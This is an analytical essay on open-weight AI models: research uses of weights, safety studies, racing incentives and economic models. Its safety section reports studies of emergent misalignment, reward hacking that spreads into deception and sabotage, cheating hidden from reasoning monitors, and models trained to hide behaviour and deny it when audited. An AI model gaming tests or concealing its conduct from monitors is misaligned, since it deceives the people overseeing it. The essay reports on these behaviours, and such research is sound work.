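Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, studied how researchers use weights in their report *The Use of Open Models in Research*. They reviewed more than 500 papers from 2019 to 2024, choosing the most cited ones that mentioned particular open models. They found 258 that needed the weights, counting a few papers twice.

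| What researchers did | Share of papers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned a model | 67% | Taught models chemistry |
| Examined its internals | 27% | Traced how training data changed its behaviour |
| Compressed it | 27% | Cut a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model to 8 billion |
| Modified it in another way | 16% | Let Llama 2 handle longer texts |
| Continued its pre-training | 8% | Added medical knowledge |
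| Combined models | 8% | Merged a general model with a biology model |
| Tested hardware | 1% | Measured how well models run on phones |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many papers did several of these things. In contrast, all 129 papers in the sample that used GPT-4 or Claude 3 sent the model prompts and studied its answers. Miller and colleagues had to search separately to find eight papers that fine-tuned a closed model. OpenAI's fine-tuning service allowed this but offered few settings and did not let researchers see what changed inside the model.

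Other fields show a similar difference. Researchers customised 40% of the open models they adopted and 18% of the closed ones, according to *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025), which covers image models as well as language models.

Fine-tuning is cheap partly because a researcher can leave most of the model alone. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2021, the original grid of weights *W* stays fixed and training adjusts two much smaller grids, *A* and *B*:

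new weights = W + BA

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, the two small grids together contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. That greatly reduces the memory needed for training.

Fine-tuning has sometimes made an open model the best at a narrow task. Researchers at Ohio State University fine-tuned several open models on chemistry problems, and one surpassed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on many of them. Results like this can advance the state of the art in one subject, but they do not show that the model has improved at anything else.

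Merging is cheaper still, because it can require no training. In its simplest form, a researcher takes a weighted average of two models' parameters:

merged weights = λ × first model + (1 − λ) × second model

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1. The two models need the same architecture, and merging usually works best when both descend from the same base model. One team merged a general model with a biology model and added some fine-tuning. The result did about as well as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, on popular medical tests. The leading laboratories have many models of their own to merge, so they could use a published merging method without anyone else's weights.

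Work on speed is more likely to help the whole industry. When a model processes 10,000 tokens, each attention head compares up to 100 million pairs. Older software stored the full table of results in a chip's relatively slow main memory. In 2022 university researchers introduced FlashAttention, which does the calculation in blocks small enough for the chip's fastest memory and never stores the whole table. At least seven other papers in the sample used it. But FlashAttention changes how the chip does the calculation and doesn't alter the weights, so its inventors could have tested it on a model they trained themselves. Counting it as a benefit of open weights is therefore generous.

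Most outside models are probably much less influential. In *Racing to Release*, Liu, Kang and Yang (2026) studied 66,935 models built on 805 popular base models and shared on Hugging Face. After adjusting for downloads, they found that a model released 100 days later than another got roughly 10% fewer "likes". Developers who want attention therefore have a reason to publish quickly. The study did not test the models, so it cannot show whether rushing makes them worse.

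### The comparison with Stable Diffusion

People who think open weights speed up progress often point to Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights became public in August 2022. Outsiders soon added many features to it, even though it was not the best image generator. ControlNet, for example, let users specify the outline of an object or the pose of a person. Others worked out how to merge models, keep a character consistent across pictures, and make animations.

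The example shows that a model can trail the leaders and still attract a lot of useful work, but people sometimes overstate it. Microsoft researchers published LoRA more than a year before Stable Diffusion's release and tested it on language models, including OpenAI's closed GPT-3. The method later became very popular with Stable Diffusion users, and some people mistakenly credit the image generator with producing it.

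Language models also differ from image generators in ways that weaken the comparison. Many Stable Diffusion users could run and fine-tune the model on a home graphics card, which is impossible with the strongest open language models. Much of the outside work on Stable Diffusion gave people more control over the pictures, while the hardest remaining problems for language models may require expensive training.

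Agent tools are the most disputed case. Outsiders have built a lot of scaffolding, but sceptics say people would have built the useful parts anyway with paid services. They are largely right, because scaffolding only has to send text to a model and act on the reply. AutoGPT, for example, was one of the first popular agent programs, and it ran on GPT-4 in 2023.

Open models can still help by making experiments cheaper. At AISI's estimated costs for its long hacking exercise, a researcher could test about 70 versions of an agent with DeepSeek V4 Pro for the price of testing one with Claude Opus. Weights also let a researcher train the model to use its tools, as Meta's researchers did with SWE-RL. If [better scaffolding is most of what general intelligence still requires], cheaper experiments matter more than the sceptics think.

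### Safety research that needs weights

Safety researchers use weights to read a model's internal activity, retrain it under controlled conditions and repeat other people's experiments. They have done all three to study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. It may give malicious advice or say that AI should enslave people.

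Researchers first found some of the strongest effects in GPT-4o, a closed model, so they did not need weights to discover the problem. They did need them to look for its cause. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes work by Soligo and colleagues (2025), who found a pattern in these numbers that models shared even after fine-tuning on different kinds of bad data. Strengthening the pattern brought out the misalignment, and removing it suppressed the misalignment. A standard way to remove such a pattern is:

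new activations = h − (h · v)v

Here *h* is the list of activations, *v* is the pattern scaled to length 1, and *h · v* measures how strongly the pattern is present. No ordinary paid service lets a customer make this change.

Another study, *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), used activations to study how far the bad behaviour spreads. It measured how similar each test question was to the fine-tuning data by comparing the activations they produced in the original model. The misalignment spread unevenly across subjects, depending on this similarity. This suggests that a safety test could miss the problem if its questions are too unlike the data that caused it.

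Released weights also let outsiders test claims that a closed company makes about its own models. In 2025 Anthropic reported that when its models learned to cheat on programming tasks, they also became deceptive and sabotaged other work. Outsiders had neither Claude's weights nor the production training environments Anthropic had used. Golechha, Black and Bloom therefore repeated the experiment at AISI with two Olmo 3 models and two gpt-oss models, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026).

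Researchers gave the models programming problems with three deliberate loopholes. For example, a model could end the program before a test could fail. In one version, the instructions described the loopholes but asked the model not to use them. In the other, the model first trained on about 70,000 invented documents that mentioned the loopholes. Reinforcement learning then rewarded any solution that passed the tests, even by cheating.

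All four models learned to cheat in the first version, but only the Olmo models did in the second. The wider misalignment was inconsistent. One small Olmo model misbehaved in up to 65% of trials in a test of whether it would frame a colleague, while other models and tests showed little change. Anthropic had found strong misalignment across all its tests, according to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. Outsiders can't tell whether the difference comes from Claude itself or from Anthropic's training.

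Golechha and colleagues also found that a common training penalty, which keeps a model close to its original behaviour, made the larger Olmo model more likely to cheat without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Someone monitoring only that reasoning would have missed the cheating.

Results can differ between families of models too. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers fine-tuned models on some ways of cheating and tested them on others. Qwen models cheated more in the new situations only when asked to, while gpt-oss models cheated more even when not asked. A researcher with access to only one company's model could easily have drawn too general a conclusion.

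Old experiments are easier to repeat when the weights remain available. Dong and colleagues found that 71.6% of papers using a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic relied on at least one version that the company had since marked for retirement, and about a third relied on one it had since shut down. Repeating a model's training still takes more than its weights, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) acknowledges.

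### Do weights help checking more than building?

Some people argue that releasing weights helps safety more than it speeds up AI. They say capability research is mainly about how to train better models, while much current safety research checks the properties of finished ones. An open-weight release usually supplies only the finished model. They add that fewer people work on safety, so more easy discoveries remain there.

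This argument can hold even if most outside research is not about safety. Suppose companies alone would make 100 capability advances and 5 safety advances in a year, and outsiders with weights would add 10 capability advances and 3 safety advances. Outsiders would increase capability progress by 10% and safety progress by 60%, even though most of their advances would be in capability.

Nobody has measured how many researchers use released weights for building and how many use them to understand models. Miller and colleagues found that researchers fine-tuned models in 67% of papers and examined their internals in 27%, which suggests that a finished model is very useful to builders as well. But they classified papers by what researchers did to the models, and the same technique can serve either purpose. For instance, researchers fine-tune models to study emergent misalignment, and they may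 examine a model's internals to make it faster.

*Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* covers 521 AI safety papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025. Of the 330 that used models whose type was known, 64% used both open and closed models, 26% only open ones and 10% only closed ones. So 90% used at least one open model, though some may only have sent it prompts.

That figure is less striking when compared with research in general. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) identified 157,446 scientific papers that used language models. Its figures imply that about 72% of those from the first half of 2026 used an open-weight family. The two studies cover different years and define their samples differently, so the gap between their figures is only weak evidence that safety researchers rely on open models more than other scientists do.

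In a more direct test, weights were less useful for checking models than the argument suggests. *AuditBench* (2026) presents 56 models that researchers had trained to hide one of 14 kinds of behaviour, such as loyalty to a particular country, and to deny it when asked. An AI agent then tried to uncover the behaviour with different sets of tools. Tools that read the model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only sent prompts and studied the answers, which an auditor could also use on a closed model.

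Weights were still useful for creating the test. The AuditBench researchers released their models so that others could try new auditing methods on them. Anthropic had earlier asked four teams to find a hidden objective in a model. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-weight version of the exercise that Anthropic later published. Outsiders can use such models to practise auditing on cases where someone already knows the answer.

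Safety methods developed this way can also reach closed models. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that closed developers frequently adopt techniques from open-weight research, and that ideas also move in the other direction. *Position* (2025), which argues that leading labs should be required to release small versions of their models, counts more than 60 safety studies based on Llama and says that several of the resulting tools moved to closed models. Neither source measures how much safer those models became.

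Most published safety work does not need the strongest models. In the count of 521 works, only 2.7% of those with a score depended on a frontier model for their main result, while another 33% benefited from stronger models but did not require them. An AI model assigned these scores, which exactly matched a human's on only five of the ten works checked. Research on model internals rarely needed a frontier model, but work on controlling untrusted models needed one more often, because a weak model may be unable to evade the controls.

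Some safety research is possible only inside a closed company. OpenAI, for example, used its then-unreleased o1 model to study whether a model could reason about safety rules before answering. Companies can also run experiments in their real training systems, as Anthropic did to study cheating. The count includes such work only if the company published it, so it probably understates how much safety research depends on models that outsiders cannot use.

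## Do open releases make companies and governments race harder?

A free model lowers the price a company can charge for a better one, which gives the company less reason to build one. But it can also leave the company with nothing to sell unless it keeps improving its own models. After DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3, two open releases that alarmed many investors, there was little sign that the leading developers of closed models hurried their next models, cut their prices or changed their spending.

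Racing means spending more, or taking less care, to reach the next level of capability before someone else does. A release could make companies race harder even if they learned nothing from it, by changing what they expect to gain from moving quickly.

### What a company can charge when a free model exists

Suppose that one company sells a closed model and everyone can also use a free one. Let f(x) be the value to a customer, in dollars a day, of a model that cost *x* to train. If the closed model cost *y* to train, the most a customer will pay for it is the difference in value:

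price per day = f(y) − f(x)

With *n* identical customers over *m* days, the company earns:

revenue = n × m × (f(y) − f(x))

A better free model reduces the revenue a company can earn from a closed one. If the closed model is worth $1.50 a day to each customer and the free one $1.00, each customer pays the 50-cent difference, or $182.50 a year. If the free model is worth $1.25, the company earns $91.25 per customer. A newcomer who needed to spend $120 per customer to build the closed model would do so in the first case but not in the second.

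The leading companies already have a model to sell and have to decide whether to improve it. If the upgrade costs *z* to train, the extra revenue is:

n × m × (f(z) − f(x)) − n × m × (f(y) − f(x)) = n × m × (f(z) − f(y))

The value of the free model doesn't change how much the company gains from the upgrade. If the upgrade is worth $2.00 a day, it raises the company's yearly revenue per customer from $182.50 to $365, a gain of $182.50. With a free model worth $1.25 a day, revenue would rise from $91.25 to $273.75, also a gain of $182.50.

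The gain shrinks if the free model is about to overtake the one the company already sells. Suppose the free model's value rises from $1.00 to $1.60 after day 100:

| Revenue per customer | First 100 days | Next 265 days | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the $1.50 model | $50 | $0 | $50 |
| Upgrade to the $2.00 model | $100 | $106 | $206 |

After the release, upgrading adds $156 per customer instead of $182.50. The release changes the company's decision only if the upgrade costs between those two amounts. If it costs $100, the company upgrades either way. The free model doesn't affect how large an upgrade is most profitable, because as long as the upgrade stays ahead of the free model, an extra dollar of training adds the same revenue whatever the free model is worth.

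Some people conclude that open models slow the race or leave it unchanged. Patent law rests on similar reasoning. It lets inventors stop others from copying their inventions, on the theory that free copying would weaken the incentive to invent.

### Why a leader might speed up anyway

The same example supports the opposite conclusion. A company that keeps its old model earns nothing after day 100, so upgrading is the only way to earn revenue, even though it adds less than it used to. A company that expects a free model as good as its own might therefore hurry to release a better one before its customers leave.

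A company that cared only about profit would instead compare the $156 with the cost of upgrading, regardless of how little it would earn otherwise. But real companies have salaries and debts to pay, and some of their leaders want to avoid advancing AI too quickly.

Suppose such a company needs $100 per customer each year to cover its other costs, and an upgrade would cost $80. The company would rather wait. Without the new free model, it can, because its old model brings in $182.50. With the new free model, its old model brings in only $50, while upgrading leaves $126 after the cost of training. The release therefore leads the company to upgrade sooner than it wanted to.

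Start-up founders' confidence may have a similar effect. Founders usually believe strongly that they will succeed, so lower expected profits may take a long time to discourage them. Until then, a strong free competitor gives them a reason to hurry.

Prestige matters too, especially among companies that release open models. A developer might prefer the whole field to slow down but still want to be known for the best free model. If a rival releases a better one, the developer may bring forward its next release.

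The simple model also assumes that a release changes prices but not the cost of training. If an upgrade would cost $200 per customer, a company would not build it for a gain of $182.50, but if an open release came with published methods that cut the cost to $120, the upgrade would be worth building even for a gain of $156. This effect is probably strongest for companies that are behind, since they have more to learn. People also gain skills by working with open models and may later join a leading laboratory, although open models may draw other researchers into ordinary business software that does not advance the frontier.

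The model also leaves out competition between closed companies. If two companies sold identical language models, each would undercut the other until neither earned much from training. Models differ, though, and a company whose model is better at programming can still charge programmers more. But a leader's closest competitor is usually another closed company. On Artificial Analysis's October index, for example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was much closer to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was, so Anthropic would have had a strong reason to keep improving even if Moonshot had released nothing.

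### How quickly a leading model loses customers

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, used weekly OpenRouter data from February 2024 to October 2026 to measure how fast a model loses market share when its developer leaves it unchanged. Half of the leading models had lost half their share of revenue within 12 weeks after a four-week launch period. After a year, the typical leading model kept about 4% of the share it started with.

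Newer models from other companies took about four-fifths of the lost share, and the developer's own newer models took between a tenth and a third. The calculation does not separate open rivals from closed ones, so it measures the overall pressure to keep improving but not how much of it comes from open releases.

The study's model of customer choice works roughly like this:

share of model i = appeal of model i / total appeal of all the options

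Appeal rises with capability and falls with price. Suppose a model has an appeal of 1 and its alternatives have a total appeal of 4, so its share is 20%. An upgrade that quadruples its appeal would raise its share to 50%, a gain of 30 percentage points. If the alternatives improve first and their total appeal rises to 16, the model's share drops to 6%. The same upgrade would then raise it to only 20%, a gain of 14 points.

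Upgrading has become less rewarding, but a company that does not upgrade loses more than two-thirds of its customers. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with prices held fixed, better rivals reduce the value of a further improvement for any model with less than about 68% of the market. This applies to every model in their data, where the largest share was 47%. Their analysis allows for many competing companies, and its result agrees with that of the simpler model.

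A model can lose market share without losing much income. The market on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical leading model's first year, so the median model still on sale at the end of that year earned only 8% less than at the start. But OpenRouter has grown faster than the largest developers' own sales. If the market had grown only as fast as those sales, the median model would have earned 67% to 78% less.

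OpenRouter's customers also switch models more readily than most large companies do, and how fast they switch depends on the type of work. Leading models lost half their share of programming requests in nine weeks and of role-play requests in 29 weeks, while their share of translation requests did not fall. A company that sells mainly to programmers therefore has less time before it needs a new model.

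### What would happen if every laboratory published everything?

In the models above, openness means a free product that competes with a closed one. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers much fuller openness, in which every laboratory publishes its findings about capabilities at once.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three laboratories each decide how much of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. Moving faster brings the rewards sooner and improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, but it leaves less time for safety research, which raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy the value of all three companies.

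A head start improves a laboratory's odds of winning against a rival by a factor of:

e^(κ × months ahead)

Here κ measures how much the market rewards speed. Gan sets it at 0.075, so a laboratory that is a year ahead is about 2.5 times as likely to win as its rival.

Each laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard, a measure of the accumulated danger, by at least:

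N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

*N* is the number of laboratories, *r* is the rate at which they discount rewards for each month of waiting, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three laboratories, a discount rate of 0.25% a month and a prize worth half the total, the threshold is about 8.3 percentage points of hazard per month. If one rule set the same pace for all three laboratories, the threshold would be *r*, or 0.25 percentage points per month.

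The contest accounts for 7.5 points of the racing threshold. Most of the rest arises because a laboratory gets all the benefit of its own speed but counts only a third of the danger it adds.

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capabilities | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
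| One rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If the laboratories publish everything immediately, they choose the same pace as under the common rule. Nobody can get ahead, so the contest disappears. Each laboratory also has less reason to do risky research. Suppose some extra research would speed up a laboratory's private project by three months. If all three laboratories share their findings, the same research speeds up everyone by one month but creates the same danger, so the laboratory gets a third of the benefit for the same risk.

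Gan gives three reasons why real releases fall short of this. Publishing with a delay gives the developer a head start, so some of the competition returns. In Gan's formula, a three-month lead over two equal rivals raises a laboratory's chance of winning from 33% to 38%. Laboratories may also keep some research private. Finally, foreign rivals can use whatever the others publish, which Gan's model does not account for.

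Today's releases are even further from Gan's ideal, because they come mostly from companies that are behind. Even if DeepSeek published everything it knows, OpenAI could still get ahead in secret. Weights also omit most of what a developer learned during training. Gan's result therefore concerns a policy that no group of leading laboratories has adopted, and it is little help in judging whether DeepSeek's or Moonshot's releases slow the race.

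Partial openness could have the opposite effect by helping more companies reach the frontier. In the same model, two racing laboratories spend 11% of their computing power on capabilities and take about 28 months, while four spend 95%, the most the model allows, and take less than 15 months. These figures assume that the industry's total danger at a given pace does not depend on the number of laboratories. If each new laboratory adds its own danger, each may race less hard, but the overall risk still rises in the cases Gan tried.

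The 18 and 69 months rest on assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capabilities, and set κ to match. The 69 months follow from those choices and from guesses about how quickly safety research reduces danger. When Gan lowered the chance that a race ends in catastrophe to 25%, the common rule still slowed the laboratories greatly, with only 0.72% of their computing power going to capabilities.

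In the model, laboratories slow down because they fear catastrophe. A company that thought the danger was negligible would see no reason to wait, even if all its rivals published everything. Zhang and colleagues leave catastrophe out and conclude that AI companies probably invest too little, because customers gain more from better models than rival companies lose. So economists can agree about how competition works and still disagree about whether a faster race is harmful.

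Companies would also be unlikely to publish everything by choice. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, describe a developer that chooses a level of openness ω between 0 (fully closed) and 1 (fully open). Before costs, the developer earns:

(ε × ω + δ × (1 − ω)) × value of the finished product

Here ε is the benefit to a developer's reputation from being open, and δ is its share of the revenue when the model is closed. A developer with a weak model may gain from openness because outside specialists can improve the model and make the whole product more valuable. A developer with a strong model can earn plenty without their help, so it tends to stay closed. Meta's practice of openly releasing models a step below its best fits this pattern. Full publication of frontier models would probably require an agreement or a law.

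### What a short lag means for a leader that pauses

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay in training the company's next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic had postponed pre-training by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment, which is how well a model's goals match its developers' intentions. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He put their lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases.

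Six weeks is also a large part of most estimates of the open-weight lag. It is 45% of the 93-day lag that Raschka measured in early December, and about a third of a four-month lag. If a leader released nothing new for three or four months and open developers kept up their pace, a free model would match the leader's best product, which is roughly what happens on day 100 in the example above.

But delaying one stage of training does not stop a company's progress. Anthropic can keep improving its existing models and running smaller experiments. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project modelled the six-week delay and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. The group thinks this figure is slightly too low.

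Amodei announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research. The AI Futures Project estimates that continuing this throughout the takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that waiting 60 to 90 days each time would delay it by about two months. Lifland supports waiting periods but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China.

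In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. That is several times longer than open-weight models usually lag behind the best closed ones, so a company that delayed that long alone would probably be overtaken by free models. This is partly why Amodei proposed that companies and governments coordinate.

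If the leader stopped, though, a follower could take longer to catch up than its present lag. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, ask how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into what China produces itself and what it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other means. If a follower normally gets half its progress from copying the leader, and the leader stops producing anything new to copy, a four-month gap could take eight months to close.

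Parrack (2026), of the research group Forethought, also thinks the lag in months is misleading. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and argues that this advantage matters more than a few months of research. As AI takes over more work, the country with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. Parrack considers several ways the argument could fail, including China pooling its chips, the United States weakening its export controls, and the United States losing its lead by accident.

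RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, suggested that Anthropic felt able to slow down partly because American companies had made distillation harder and Chinese developers had started to fall behind. If so, close competition from open-weight models had previously made the company reluctant to pause. This is an outsider's interpretation, and another commenter asked whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural break between training runs.

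The closest competition would still come from other American companies. In Gan's model, if one of three laboratories slows to the pace a common rule would set, its rivals reduce the share of computing power they devote to capabilities only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would bring if it applied to everyone.

Leading companies can speed up the race by trying to stay in front. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive writes that leading the field helps the company persuade others to adopt its safety practices, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic's approach encourages other companies not only to copy its safety work but also to race for superintelligence, and that Anthropic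 could influence them from second place.

Zhang and colleagues' model suggests that closed companies would still face some pressure to race even if they all agreed to pause. It assumes a free alternative that improves as fast as the frontier, so every closed company would keep losing customers to it during the pause. Open developers that depend on distillation might not keep up that pace. But they could continue to improve using their own methods and chips, which would make it harder for closed companies to keep to the agreement.

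A company that paused could lose customers to Chinese developers even if those developers kept their weights private. Moonshot, for example, could sell access to a strong closed model. Publishing the weights adds to the pressure mainly by letting many hosts offer the model cheaply, including to customers who would not send their data to a Chinese company.

### What companies did after DeepSeek R1

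If open releases make leading companies race harder, the effect should have been visible after DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025. A week later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company would "pull up some releases", which is direct evidence that OpenAI at least wanted to move faster. Its next reasoning model, o3-mini, came out on January 31, but that release was probably not brought forward, because Altman had said three days before R1's release that o3-mini would arrive in about two weeks.

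DeepSeek charged about a tenth as much as its established competitors, but their prices hardly changed after it released R1. Zhang and colleagues examined whether the prices of the most expensive models fell in the eight weeks after the release. Their estimate implies that the price of a model costing ten times as much as DeepSeek V3 changed by only about 7% relative to the price of one costing the same as V3.

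That evidence is weaker than it first appears, because companies seldom change the price of an existing model. They usually compete by releasing a new one that offers more for the same money. Across the whole period, the price of a given level of capability fell by about 71% a year, almost entirely through new models. If a company responded to R1 by making its next model cheaper or better, a comparison of existing models' prices would miss it.

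DeepSeek's R1 took little income from the market leader, even on OpenRouter, where customers could switch models easily. In February 2025, the month after R1 came out, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still received 83% of all paid revenue on the platform. It lost three-quarters of its share within four weeks after Anthropic released its own next model. Revenue does understate the use of a cheap model like R1.

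R1 also did not lead to lower spending across the industry. The four largest American cloud companies planned to invest about $325 billion in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 exceeded $500 billion. Those companies might have spent as much without DeepSeek, since demand for AI was growing rapidly. But the figures are evidence against the idea that a good, cheap model would lead the top companies to stop building data centres.

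### What companies did after Kimi K3

Moonshot presented K3 on July 17, 2026. That day, shares in Zhipu (Z.ai) fell 28% and shares in MiniMax fell 16%, according to 强调Next's *Kimi K3发布后，最慌的不是英伟达* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese technology site. Zhipu's shares fell almost another 20% on the next trading day, for a total loss of about 42%. Both companies also release open-weight models, so their products were among the closest substitutes for K3. The fall fits the simple model's prediction that a better free model reduces what competing developers can earn.

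Investors reacted to the launch before anyone could download the model. Moonshot published the weights on July 27 (Ferreira, 2026, *Moonshot AI releases weights for Kimi-K3, firing a shot across the bow*). Investors may have expected Moonshot to release the weights, but a strong closed model from the company could also have hurt Zhipu's share price.

Other events make the effect of Kimi K3's release harder to isolate. *Kimi K3 时刻：中美 AI 产业链叙事要变天？* (Dolphin Research [海豚研究], 2026) noted that an interest-rate rise in South Korea and geopolitical tension had also pushed markets down that week. *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils 'world's largest' open AI model Kimi K3* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models a month before K3's launch. Investors and customers had therefore just learned that they could lose access to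 leading American models, which made K3 more attractive regardless of its price or quality.

Reports also differed on how much cheaper K3 was. Ferreira reported that it was up to ten times cheaper than Anthropic's and OpenAI's models when a service had already processed and stored part of the request. Dolphin Research thought K3 had no short-term advantage in value for money or speed because Moonshot was short of chips. A free licence does not help customers much if there are too few chips to run the model.

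Liu (2026) writes in *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?* that K3 revived doubts about Silicon Valley's expensive approach to AI, but that analysts expected demand for computing power to keep rising. Cheaper models can increase that demand if people use them much more.

The leading companies did not visibly rush to answer K3. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) described the frontier in mid-August as "sort of paused", though there was no formal agreement to slow down. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 46 days after K3's launch. OpenAI and Anthropic had been releasing a new model every 51 days on average, so the timing looks ordinary. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether it would have released Fable 5.1 later without K3. A plan to vet new models before release may also have slowed all the American companies at the same time.

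Reactions were clearer among companies that publish weights. Meta returned to open weights the month after K3's launch, and Amazon released its first open-weight model in December. Both companies had other reasons to release weights, and they may have begun training before K3 appeared. Still, rivalry over who has the best open model seems to have led to more open releases, which fits the argument about prestige, though none of those releases raised the frontier.

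### Why governments may respond differently

A government does not need to earn back the cost of a model. It may care more about military and economic power, and may believe that the first country to gain a large enough lead can keep it. It would then care little about the revenue lost to a free model.

Suppose a government believes that a 12-month lead would be decisive, and its own developers are 24 months behind. It might decide the race is lost and spend its money on other ways to protect itself. If an open release lets its researchers start from a model only four months behind the frontier, catching up becomes realistic and spending more on AI makes sense. In this case, openness strengthens the strategic reasons to race, even though it weakens the commercial ones.

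Copying can also make a race less valuable to win. If rivals soon obtain the winner's model, the winner's advantage is brief and the losers have less to fear. By the same reasoning, protecting weights from theft could make governments race harder, because a secure lead is worth more. But copying reduces the incentive to race only if rivals can obtain the most advanced model. When Chinese companies publish models and American companies keep better ones secret, the American government sees its lead shrink without gaining any assurance that rivals would share a breakthrough.

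Kimi K3 increased the pressure on Washington. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) cited analysts who said the model could narrow the American lead to weeks, although Raschka's figures put K3 about three months behind. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described American AI policy as at a crossroads. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) argued that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

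That pressure need not speed up frontier work. If American officials worry mainly that other countries will adopt Chinese models, they can support cheaper American ones. But if they worry about losing a technological lead, they are more likely to resist limits on the leading companies. Amodei, who wants to slow down, still rejects a full pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. In September 2026 the White House and six AI and chip companies signed an accord on safety controls and audits, but as Gan points out, it did not limit how fast the companies could advance.

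In China, the effect of open models is hard to separate from the government's existing ambitions. The Straits Times noted that China had made leadership in AI a national priority. Free access to strong models may have made that goal look more achievable, but the government would probably have spent heavily on AI anyway.

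## Does the answer depend on what general intelligence still requires?

Two people can agree that Kimi K3.1 Pro is about three months behind the best closed models and that anyone may download it, yet disagree about whether its release brings AGI closer. They often disagree because they expect different obstacles, such as a shortage of chips, ideas, or people to test those ideas.

### If computing power is the obstacle

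On the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued for scaling up language models. He said he was playing devil's advocate against his guest, but that he had friends in the field who believed the argument. Language models then had fewer than a trillion parameters, he said, while a human brain has perhaps 10 to 30 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells. By that comparison the models were at least ten times too small, so their failures did not surprise him. He added that bigger models had kept learning to do things smaller ones could not, such as school mathematics.

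Models have grown since then. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters are 9% to 28% of Patel's estimate for the brain, depending on which end of the range is used. But a parameter is not equivalent to a synapse, so nobody can predict when AGI will arrive from when the two numbers will match.

If Patel's argument is right, free weights do little to speed progress. Suppose the next advance needs a training run that uses 100 units of computing power, and a released model took 20. A company that continues training from the released weights might save up to 20 units, but it still needs the other 80. A leading laboratory saves nothing, because it already has a better model to start from. The release would matter mainly if it changed how much companies spend on chips.

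Google DeepMind's experience offers some support for the computing-power view. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the company's usual trend, and the company credited more computing power and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). No open-weight model has clearly led on a broad measure, which also fits this view, since most open developers have far fewer chips. But it would fit equally well if the leaders were ahead because of methods they keep secret. Stronger evidence against the computing-power view would be a developer with a tenth of the leaders' chips taking the lead on private tests and keeping it for several releases.

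### If new ideas are the obstacle

Patel's guest was François Chollet, who created the Keras programming library and worked at Google at the time. Chollet tests AI with ARC puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle is meant to use a new rule, so memory helps little. In 2024 children could solve many of these puzzles, but language models could not.

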